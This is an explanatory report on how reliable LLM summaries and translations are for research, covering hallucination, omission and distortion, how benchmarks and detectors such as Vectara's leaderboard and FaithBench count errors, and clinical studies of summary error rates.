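# Are LLM summaries and translations reliable enough to use in research?

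## What counts as reliable enough for research?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers use them to condense papers, answer questions from many documents, copy numbers from studies into tables, and read texts in languages they don't know. Each of these tasks starts from a source text, and the output is faithful if it agrees with that source.

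A summary is faithful if it matches its source, whether or not the source is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test set of machine-written summaries, gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but misrepresents the passage. Researchers have at least as much reason to worry about the opposite case, a faithful summary of a mistaken paper.

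### Why fluent wording is no sign of accuracy

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a loop in which the model computes probabilities for the next token, draws one, adds it to the text so far and starts again. To get a summary or translation, the user puts the paper and an instruction into the prompt (the text the model receives), and the model runs this loop to produce the output. The source strongly affects the probabilities, so the output usually stays on the subject, but no step in the loop checks a finished sentence against the source. A model can reread and correct its own draft, but it does so by running the same loop again.

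In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why this process gets wording right more easily than facts. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, whereas a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. The researchers prove a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. They argue that later training reduces the problem without removing it because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing.

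That argument is about facts a model has to recall, so it applies only partly to summarising, where the facts are in the prompt. It suggests what a model may add when a paper omits a detail such as the sample size or states it unclearly, and why the addition reads as smoothly as the text around it. Models can also make mistakes about text that is in the prompt. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and every answer was 2 or 3 instead of 1. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with answers as high as 7. Newer models have since replaced these, and counting letters is awkward for a program that handles tokens, so the example shows that such errors are possible but is little evidence of how common they are.

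In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on writing a literature review. They recommend treating the result as a list of claims to verify, and they warn against taking a tool's confidence as a sign that it is right.

### The kinds of error

An invented abstract makes the differences easier to see:

> We randomly assigned 120 adults aged 65 to 80 with mild insomnia to eight weeks of evening light therapy or to a waiting list, 60 to each. Sleep increased by 24 minutes a night with light therapy and by 9 minutes on the waiting list. Daytime alertness did not differ between the groups. Eleven people in the light-therapy group dropped out, most because of headaches. Light therapy may lengthen sleep in older adults with mild insomnia, but longer trials are needed.

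The following summary would be faithful: "In a randomised trial of 120 adults aged 65 to 80 with mild insomnia, eight weeks of evening light therapy added about 15 minutes of sleep a night compared with a waiting list. It made no difference to alertness, and 11 of the 60 people receiving it dropped out, mostly because of headaches. The authors want longer trials." The table compares it with faulty versions.

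| Error | Faulty sentence in a summary | Matching error in a translation |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic hallucination | "Light therapy also improved daytime alertness." | Mistranslation: "did not differ" becomes "differed" |
| Extrinsic hallucination | "Participants sat in front of a 10,000-lux lamp." | Addition, or over-translation: "light therapy" becomes "blue-light therapy" |
| Omission | "Light therapy added about 15 minutes of sleep a night" (and nothing about the dropouts) | Omission: the sentence about headaches has gone |
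| Distortion of scope | "Light therapy may help people with insomnia sleep longer." | Under-translation: "mild insomnia" becomes "sleep problems" |
| Distortion of certainty | "Light therapy lengthens sleep in older adults with mild insomnia." | Under-translation: "may lengthen" becomes "lengthens" |

Hallucination is content that the source does not support. The definition goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), which also split it into intrinsic and extrinsic kinds. In the sharper wording of the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while the source can neither confirm nor refute an extrinsic one. The lamp in the table may well have been a 10,000-lux lamp. Nobody can tell from the abstract. (Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for something else, output that contradicts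 the training data or the outside world, so the word needs care when comparing papers.)

Omissions are harder to classify as errors, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. An omission is an error only when the reader needed the missing information for their purpose. A 2025 study of hospital discharge letters, *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, counts an omission as an error if the information was necessary for safe and effective care. By that kind of standard, the missing headaches matter to a doctor but not to someone counting trials of light therapy.

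The number of errors found in an LLM's output can depend on what it is compared with. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared answers from LLMs and human experts to questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 left out 67 points that the experts had made, with no hallucinations or distortions, but it also made 62 points that the papers supported and the experts had left out. Most of its omissions therefore seem less worrying. The exceptions were on questions about method, where the models often left out sample size, country of origin and possible errors in the papers, all of which a researcher would want to know. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan, Patil and Abdel Latif, 2026) also found more omissions than fabrications. Of 80 summaries of software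 bug reports, about 48% lacked information and 12% contained something fabricated.

Distortion keeps the topic and most of the facts but changes their scope, certainty, emphasis or attribution. The kind that will come up most is overgeneralisation, which states a finding more broadly than the source does. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from human writing. A paper reported a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and dieting among adolescents. The press version would pass a check for the right topic, but it changed fathers to parents, adolescents to kids, and the correlation to a possible cause of eating disorders.

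Distortion and hallucination overlap. If an abstract covers only older adults with mild insomnia, a summary that says "people with insomnia" is, strictly speaking, unsupported. The ten-part scheme in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), made for summaries of financial texts, counts both overgeneralisation and dropped qualifiers as hallucination. One study's hallucination rate can therefore include errors that another study leaves out or counts separately.

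The table's translation labels come from a scheme that Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, adapted from MQM, a standard system for marking translation errors. They studied exam questions that the translation service DeepL had translated into European languages, and found that single mistranslated words caused much of the damage. A French version rendered "wrong" as "faux", which turned a moral judgement into a factual one. A Danish version changed a shorter stopping distance to a shorter stopping time, and a Slovenian version changed feet to metres, which made the calculation wrong. One German translation was accurate but reproduced an error in the English question, which said "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets".

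### What an error costs

How much any of this matters depends on what the researcher does with the output. Five uses cover most cases.

- Deciding what to read. An invented detail costs a few wasted minutes, because the reader opens the paper and finds out. An omission can cost the paper itself: if the summary leaves out the one result that made it relevant, nobody opens it and nobody learns of the mistake.
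- Understanding a paper without reading all of it. Here distortion does the most harm. The reader comes away with a belief that is roughly right and somewhat too strong, and may repeat it in a paper of their own.
- Extracting a number. One wrong digit, unit or group label can go straight into a statistical analysis. On the other hand the correct figure usually sits in one place in the source, so checking is cheap.
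- Quoting. The words either match or they do not, and a text search settles it. A translated quotation is more awkward, since two different renderings can both be correct and a search finds neither in the original.
- Analysing a whole corpus, for instance thousands of articles that no one will read individually. Scattered errors mostly add noise. Errors that lean one way bias the result, however rare each one looks: a model that tends to drop "may" would make a study of scientific caution find too little caution.

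Whether an LLM summary or translation is reliable enough for a given research use depends on how often errors occur, how serious they are, whether the reader would notice them, and how well the alternative would have performed.

The more common kind of error can be less often serious. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who all worked for Tortus AI, had 50 doctors check notes that GPT-4 (a 2023 version) wrote from recorded consultations. The starting prompts came from Tortus AI's product. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts were left out. They counted an error as major if it could change diagnosis or treatment, which was true of 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations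 are more likely to cause harm. This is true per error, but there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a doctor relying on these notes would have encountered major omissions more often.

Error rates don't measure whether a reader would notice the errors. Thellmann and colleagues had their annotators mark omissions only in the source text, because the translation contains nothing to mark. A reader who doesn't know the source language therefore can't see what was left out. Invented content does appear in the output, but even trained people miss it. The annotators for FaithBench were mostly specialists in detecting hallucinations, yet Bao and colleagues report that agreement in the first round of marking could be as low as zero before discussion raised it. Bao and colleagues had picked summaries on which automatic error detectors disagreed, so everyday errors are presumably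 easier to spot.

Human accounts of sources are often less reliable than people assume. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of whether medical papers correctly represent the sources they cite. About 17% of the citations misrepresented the source, including 8% that did so seriously, with no improvement since the 1980s. One author had cited a paper for "42 patients" when it described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a sample studied by Wührl and colleagues, news reports and tweets changed the stated certainty of a finding 60% of the time and made it more general 49% of the time. Both figures are probably too high, since the sample excluded near-verbatim reports and the annotators agreed only weakly. Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript as GPT-4, and the clinicians'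 notes contained slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions.

The paper's own abstract is not a safe fallback either. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) collected surveys that checked abstracts against the full papers. In one survey from the late 1990s, between 18% and 68% of abstracts, depending on the medical journal, gave data that the paper contradicted or did not contain. The average in psychology journals of the same period was 13%. Abstracts may have improved since, but some still overstate results. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, from 2026, found spin, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging", in 25 of 71 trials. An LLM that summarises such an abstract faithfully will repeat the spin.

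Sometimes the only alternative to an LLM translation is not reading the text at all. A historian with letters in a language they cannot read may still gain a lot from a translation with known faults, provided their conclusions do not depend on how single words are translated.

### From wrong claims to wrong summaries

Studies report error rates in two units. A claim-level rate is the share of single statements that are wrong. A summary-level rate is the share of whole summaries with at least one wrong statement. The second is nearly always much higher. If a share *p* of claims is wrong, a summary has *n* claims, and errors strike independently of each other, the chance of at least one error is

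1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each claim in a summary has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a 30-claim summary has a 45% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98^30). The chance is 18% for a 10-claim summary and 87% for a 100-claim report. To bring the 30-claim summary below 5%, the error rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.17%, or one claim in 585.

Errors in a summary are often not independent. A model that confuses the treatment group with the control group, for example, will get every comparison between them wrong. Suppose each summary makes 30 claims and 2% of all claims are wrong. If claims are right or wrong in groups of three, each summary has ten independent chances of error, and 18% of summaries contain at least three wrong claims. If errors cluster completely, 2% of summaries could be entirely wrong and the rest perfect. If no summary has more than one error, 60%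 have one. A claim-level error rate of 2% is therefore compatible with anything from 2% to 60% of summaries being faulty.

When errors cluster, spot-checking works better, because a reader is more likely to find an error in the first few claims they check in a bad summary. But clustering is a problem for corpus work if the errors are concentrated in one kind of text, such as older documents or a particular language, because the average error rate hides a group of sources that the model handles badly.

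The notes studied by Asgari and colleagues averaged about 29 sentences, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence would put a hallucination in roughly 35% of notes if errors were independent. But the errors clustered. One of the 18 set-ups, in which GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 of the 450 notes. Treating that batch separately lowers the estimate to about 31%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest rate matches the per-sentence figure for these notes, and counting by note instead would make it about twenty times higher.

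## How are errors in summaries counted, and can the counts be trusted?

Researchers look for errors in summaries by comparing each summary with its source. People can do this, or a program can, using a small classifier, a claim-by-claim check or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output). Programs are far cheaper, so researchers can use them to compare dozens of models on thousands of texts. But developers test the programs against human labels, so mistakes in the labels also distort the automatic counts.

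### Four ways to look for errors

Human annotation is slow if people do it carefully. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators mark every doubtful span in a summary, label it and note their reasons. Software helped by highlighting the source sentences closest in meaning. At least two people read each summary, first alone and then in discussion. They used three labels:

- Unwanted: the span contradicts the source, or it neither follows from the source nor is true.
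- Benign: the source does not support the span, but general knowledge or common sense does, so a reader would accept it or even welcome it.
- Questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

Agreement on which summaries were clearly faithful and which had unwanted content was 0.749 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Including the borderline cases lowered it to 0.582.

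The final label also depends on how researchers combine the annotators' marks. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for two older sets of news summaries. In SummEval, a summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. In QAGS-C, three annotators judge each sentence, and the summary counts as unfaithful if a majority rejects any sentence. If only one annotator doubts one sentence, the summary fails under SummEval's rule but passes under QAGS-C's.

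Entailment classifiers are small models trained to decide whether one text follows from another. A classifier should give a low score to the faulty sentence from the invented abstract in the previous section, "Light therapy also improved daytime alertness," when comparing it with "Daytime alertness did not differ between the groups." An early system, SummaC, scored each summary sentence against each source sentence and combined the results. This works badly when a correct statement draws on several parts of the source. "Added about 15 minutes of sleep" is correct, but no single sentence in the abstract supports it because the figure comes from a subtraction.

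In a claim-by-claim check, an LLM breaks the summary into short statements ("120 adults took part", "they were aged 65 to 80"), and a classifier or a second LLM checks whether the source supports each one. This shows where the errors are and gives an error rate per claim. But false alarms add up across claims, as errors do, so a checker that rarely rejects a supported claim can still fail many summaries that contain no errors.

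An LLM judge is given the source and the summary and asked whether the summary contains anything unsupported. It can combine information from different sentences, but it may favour text from its own model family. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark therefore uses three judges from different companies. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) looked for this bias in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from documents supplied to it, and found little. As a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash counted 29 hallucinated responses from OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 31 of its own.

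### Vectara's leaderboard

A widely cited count of hallucinations in summaries comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting them. Its leaderboard uses an in-house classifier, HHEM, which gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

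The original set had about 1,000 short articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. Tamber and colleagues give a median length of 217 words, and a quarter of the articles had 42 words or fewer. In November 2023, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) listed hallucination rates of 3.0% for GPT-4, 3.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5.1% for Llama 2 70B. By early 2025, it listed 1.5% for GPT-4o and 1.3% for an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of that drop may come from a change in how errors were measured, because Vectara replaced the first version of HHEM between those dates.

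The leaderboard could no longer separate the best models once they all scored near 1%. In late 2025 Vectara launched a harder one with 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in ten fields including science, medicine and law. Vectara classifies roughly half of the articles as high-complexity, such as a technical manual on how a chip's start-up mode is set. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary under 20% of the passage's length.

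The rates went up sharply. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, scored 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Models hallucinated more on longer and more complex articles. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the figures show how models performed in late 2025.

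The new set is much closer than the old one to how researchers would use these models, since most papers would fit within 32,000 tokens. But the jump from about 1% to over 10% does not necessarily mean that models make more mistakes per sentence on hard texts, because longer articles allow longer summaries. If a model hallucinates in 1.5% of short summaries, and its summaries become five times as long with no change in quality, about 7% of them will contain a hallucination (1 − 0.985^5).

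Vectara has a commercial interest in making hallucination look like a problem and HHEM look like a good detector. It also keeps the articles private, which stops developers from training on them but means outsiders can't check the scores. However, Vectara staff helped write FaithBench and the paper by Tamber and colleagues, which both report poor results for HHEM.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

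A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In early 2025, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* used the original short articles to compare four reasoning models with similar models that answer directly.

| Developer | Direct model | Rate | Reasoning model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | 3.9% | R1 | 14.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
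| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% |

Reasoning itself doesn't seem to cause R1's higher rate, at least for this pair of models. To test whether the extra steps lead the model away from the source, Vectara pasted R1's reasoning into V3's prompt and asked V3 to write the summary from it. V3's rate fell slightly, to 3.3%. When the prompt simply told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%.

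R1 seems instead to add unrequested background knowledge. One article in the set consists of 13 words about a television show and its hosts. R1's summary called the show South Korean, which is true but not stated in the article. In another case, R1 described "plants" in a "grow house" as cannabis.

To see how common this was, Vectara took 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's, and asked five annotators to read both. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. The hallucinations were benign in 33 of R1's summaries and 7 of V3's, which leaves 13 summaries with worse errors for R1 and 12 for V3.

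Whether benign additions matter depends on the research. R1 also added "COVID-19" to a report that gave case numbers for "the disease" as of 14 March. This makes no difference to someone who wants to know how many cases there were, but it would give a historian studying when newspapers started to use the name a wrong data point.

The same test gives a rough idea of HHEM's own mistakes. Vectara chose pairs in which HHEM had flagged exactly one summary, so HHEM had flagged 50 of the 100 summaries, while the annotators found hallucinations in 65. Vectara reports that HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's, which makes 21 disagreements. If those percentages refer to the same 100 summaries, HHEM missed hallucinations in 18 summaries and wrongly flagged 3. Summaries chosen this way are not typical, but the result suggests that HHEM misses hallucinations more often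 than it raises false alarms.

On the harder set, the reasoning models that Vectara names again had error rates above 10%. The launch figures don't separate benign additions from other counted errors, so we can't tell from them whether the explanation for R1 also applies to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

### How accurate are the detectors?

FaithBench tests both LLMs and the detectors used to find errors in their summaries. It contains 750 summaries, written by ten LLMs from 75 short passages. Its error rates are far higher than those in ordinary use because it consists of disputed cases. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of the ten, with unwanted content in 40% of its summaries.

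A model's rank by "hallucination rate" can depend on whether true additions count as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came joint third, at 48%, when only unwanted content was counted. It came seventh, at 83%, when questionable and benign content was counted too, because so many of its additions were benign.

The detectors did badly. Bao and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a detector flags and the share of good ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The best detector, a claim-by-claim check with GPT-4o, scored 62%, and HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version of Vectara's detector, scored 52%. For 9 of the 13 detectors in the error analysis, over 70% of the mistakes came from passing summaries with unwanted content as faithful.

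This is too harsh a judgement of detectors in general, because Bao and colleagues had used several of these detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, to find the disputed cases. Tamber and colleagues also tested detectors on three other sets. For FaithBench, they left out summaries whose worst label was benign or questionable, so their figures differ somewhat from the originals. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

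| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o, claim by claim | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 65.3 |
| o3-mini-high, whole summary | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |
| o3-mini-high, claim by claim | 77.3 | 74.6 | 69.2 | 67.4 |

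On less contrived material, the LLM judges were correct about 75% to 85% of the time, which is useful but well below a reference standard. Splitting a summary into claims helped on FaithBench but mostly hurt elsewhere, possibly because FaithBench's errors are subtle enough to require checking each claim closely, while on easier summaries the extra false alarms outweigh the benefit.

The prompt's wording also affects how well an LLM judge performs, and the effect is unpredictable. Bao and colleagues found that a short prompt did better than a longer one from FACTS Grounding with all four OpenAI models they tried. When Tamber and colleagues tested slightly different versions of both prompts on FaithBench, without the borderline summaries, the FACTS Grounding prompt did better with GPT-4o and o3-mini-high. Anyone who reports an LLM judge's verdicts should therefore publish the prompt along with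 the model's name.

Tamber and colleagues also built a better judge, FaithJudge. Before grading a summary, FaithJudge is given other summaries of the same article, with annotators' marks showing which words were wrong, which part of the source they conflict with, and how serious the problem is. FaithBench has ten summaries per article, so the judge could use nine as examples when grading the tenth. With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84%, from 69% with the best ordinary prompt. More examples helped it catch more hallucinations but also led to slightly more false alarms. A vote among several models did no better than o3-mini-high alone.

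FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 faithful ones (87%). It was of little use on borderline cases, flagging 34 of 84 benign summaries (40%) and 38 of 67 questionable ones (57%).

The examples probably help because models tend to make mistakes on the same parts of an article, so nine annotated summaries show where a new one is likely to go wrong. But FaithJudge needs human annotations for each article it works on. It suits a leaderboard that reuses the same articles for every new model, but a researcher with new papers has no such annotations and must use an ordinary judge.

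### Errors in the human labels

All of these accuracy figures treat the human labels as correct. Two papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that.

A summary is supposed to count as unfaithful if even one sentence lacks support. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators who give one label to a whole summary accept it if most of it is right. They had no human labels for single sentences, so they asked five open-weight LLMs (models that anyone can download) to judge every sentence in four test sets. They then scored each summary strictly, by its lowest sentence score, and leniently, by the average of its sentence scores.

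On two of the sets, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the human labels correlated better with the average than with the strict version for all five models. On the other two sets, this was true for three of the five models. The gaps were modest. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the correlation on HaluEval was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the strict version.

Errors by the LLM judges could produce the same pattern, because wrongly rejecting one good sentence drops the strict score to zero but hardly changes the average. Zhang and colleagues proved that such errors can't account for the result as long as the judges' error rate stays below a certain threshold. They then labelled 492 sentences by hand and found that every model's error rate was below it.

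They also looked for mistakes in the human labels. They picked out summaries that humans had labelled faithful but in which all five LLMs had rejected at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in AggreFact-Other. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of them per dataset and confirmed that 61 of the 78 rejected sentences were unfaithful.

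The HaluEval result is weaker evidence about annotators than it looks. The dataset's makers had ChatGPT write hallucinated summaries, and the faithful ones are reference summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, some with stray website text. The labels therefore reflect how the dataset was built at least as much as anyone's reading of the summaries. The 40% for AggreFact-Other is stronger evidence, though it comes from a hand check of 28 sentences.

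Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the summaries in QAGS-C and SummEval, and collected the cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree. Two of the paper's authors then re-judged all 41 such cases from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval. When both models contradicted the original label, the two authors sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval. Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C was 88% against the original labels and 96% against the new ones.

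However, the adjudicators saw each model's verdict, the reasons given for it, and the exact words it flagged. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the label, and the two models' verdicts counted as votes. Nobody rechecked the summaries on which the models and the original label agreed, so errors that all three had missed stayed in the data.

When both models found a hallucination in a summary that the original label called faithful, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases. When both models cleared a summary that the label called faulty, the adjudicators agreed with them in 27 of 40. An explanation of what is wrong with particular words is persuasive, so some of the 43 may be quibbles that an unprompted reader would have let pass. But an unsupported phrase is easy to miss until someone points it out, and then easy to confirm, so most of the 43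 were probably real hallucinations.

Both papers therefore suggest that human labels miss errors, especially where people give one label to a whole summary. If so, some of the "false alarms" in published tests of detectors must be real errors, and strict detectors are better than their scores. Zhang and colleagues say that ranking detectors by agreement with such labels also favors lenient ones. This should be less of a problem in FaithBench, because its annotators marked individual spans and each summary's label came from its worst mark, but Tamber and colleagues still noticed some wrong annotations there.

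### Correcting a rate for the detector's mistakes

A hallucination rate from an imperfect detector can be adjusted if its accuracy is known. Sensitivity is the share of faulty summaries that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of faithful ones that it passes. The flags consist of real catches and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

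Solving for the true rate gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of summaries, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true error rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. In a batch of 1,000 summaries, about 67 are faulty. The detector catches 53 of them and misses about 14. It also flags 47 of the 933 good summaries, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

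With these values, a model that made no errors would still have a measured error rate of 5%, so the formula gives a negative result for any observed rate below that. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3% on Vectara's harder set would become −2.3%. The assumed specificity must therefore be too low for that set, and HHEM has to pass at least about 96.7% of the faithful summaries there. With a specificity of 0.97 and a sensitivity of 0.80, the true rate would be 0.4% for Flash-Lite and 13.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. With 0.98 and 0.60, the rates would be 2.2% and 20%. Both pairs of values are guesses, and the published rates are consistent with either.

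FaithJudge's measured specificity of 0.87 doesn't help here, because it comes from summaries that Bao and colleagues chose for their difficulty. A detector's sensitivity and specificity depend on the kind of text it checks, and they may also differ between the models under test. The formula keeps two models in the same order only if the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity for both. HHEM flags many benign additions, so a model that makes a lot of them will look worse than one that makes the same number of serious errors and adds nothing.

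Checking a sample by hand avoids the need for borrowed values. Suppose a detector has flagged 100 of 1,000 summaries. A researcher reads 50 of the flagged ones and finds 27 faulty, then reads 100 of the other 900 and finds 2 faulty. Scaled up, that gives an estimated 54 faulty summaries among the flagged and 18 among the rest, for a total of 72, or 7.2%. Most of the uncertainty is in the unflagged group. Finding 2 in 100 is compatible with a true share from 0.2% to 7%, or between 2 and 63 missed summaries, so extra reading time is better spent on summaries the detector didn't flag.

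### Why omissions go uncounted

Each of the methods above checks whether the source supports the statements in a summary, so none of them detects omissions. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate while writing cautious summaries that are of little use. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations altogether by copying parts of the article. A summary that said only "This paper reports a trial of light therapy" would also get a perfect score if that were true. Vectara's 20% limit prevents wholesale copying, and Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, but neither shows whether the summaries include the important facts.

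To measure omissions, a checker starts from the source instead of the summary, lists the points a reader needs, and checks which of them the summary contains. For the light-therapy trial, a doctor's list might have six entries: who took part, the comparison with a waiting list, the 15 minutes of extra sleep, the unchanged alertness, the dropouts with headaches, and the call for longer trials. The summary "Light therapy added about 15 minutes of sleep a night compared with a waiting list" contains nothing false but covers only two of the six points.

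The list of important points depends on the summary's purpose, so a benchmark for omissions has to include a description of the intended reader. At least two people should write the list independently, to check whether they agree. They should do this before they see the summary, because seeing it would influence what they consider important.

The points also need to be weighted by importance. A 200-word summary of an 8,000-word paper leaves out nearly everything, so a raw count of missing sentences would make all such summaries look equally bad. The doctors who checked consultation notes for Asgari and colleagues dealt with this by separating major omissions from minor ones.

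This takes more expert time than marking unsupported phrases, which is probably one reason benchmarks rarely attempt it. An LLM could list what matters instead, but a model that omits the headaches from its summary of the trial may well omit them from the list too.

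## How often do summaries misstate or omit what a document says?

Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors have compared LLM summaries with patients' records. Models given the text to summarise seldom make dangerous errors, but they often add or change something, and they leave out something relevant at least as often. Published rates vary greatly, partly because researchers count different things.

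### Clinical summaries

Kornblith (2025) tested how GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised 100 emergency visits in San Francisco (*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*). At Stanford, an LLM system called MedAgentBrief emailed draft summaries of hospital stays to 11 doctors for ten weeks, according to the medical news site epocrates. The doctors gave safety feedback on 100 drafts, and TechTarget reported the results in 2026. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on Epic IP Insights, a summarising tool in a seven-hospital group's record software. The table compares these with the consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues studied.

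| Test | Model | Hallucinations | Omissions | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts | 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major |
| Kornblith | GPT-4 | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries | Mean harm score 0.57 out of 7 |
| TechTarget on the Stanford pilot | MedAgentBrief | 2% of summaries | 25% of summaries | 88% of summaries had no potential for harm |
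| Yesil Science on the preprint | Epic IP Insights | 11.79% of statements | – | – |

The 1.47% and 42% figures are much closer than they look, because Asgari and colleagues counted sentences. Their 1.47% works out to errors in roughly a third of whole notes, and different prompts and source texts could easily explain the remaining gap. Clinical Trials Arena reported a similar summary-level result from a 2024 pilot, in which GPT-4o included incorrect information in 21 of 50 summaries of medical notes.

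Kornblith also counted inaccuracies, where the summary misreports something in the notes, and found them in 10% of GPT-4's summaries. A third of GPT-4's summaries had no errors of any kind, compared with a tenth of GPT-3.5's. Only three errors scored 4 or more for harm, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

Kornblith found that hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that covers what should happen next, as did Asgari and colleagues. In the consultation notes, 30% of the hallucinations were negations, which contradicted something said in the consultation. Kornblith found omissions mainly in the physical examination and the history of the current complaint. In the consultation notes, 55% of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problems.

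Stanford's 2% figure for hallucinations is probably too low. The doctors were treating patients, not searching drafts for errors, so they could report only what they noticed. They also reported inaccuracies in 20% of the summaries, some of which another study might have called hallucinations. Their impressions of time saved were unreliable too. They thought each draft saved them more than ten minutes, but time logs showed three at most (Stanford University, 2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 admissions that also suggests doctors miss errors in AI drafts. Junior doctors edited AI drafts less than human ones, but the senior doctors who reviewed the results found more inaccuracies in the notes that had started as AI drafts.

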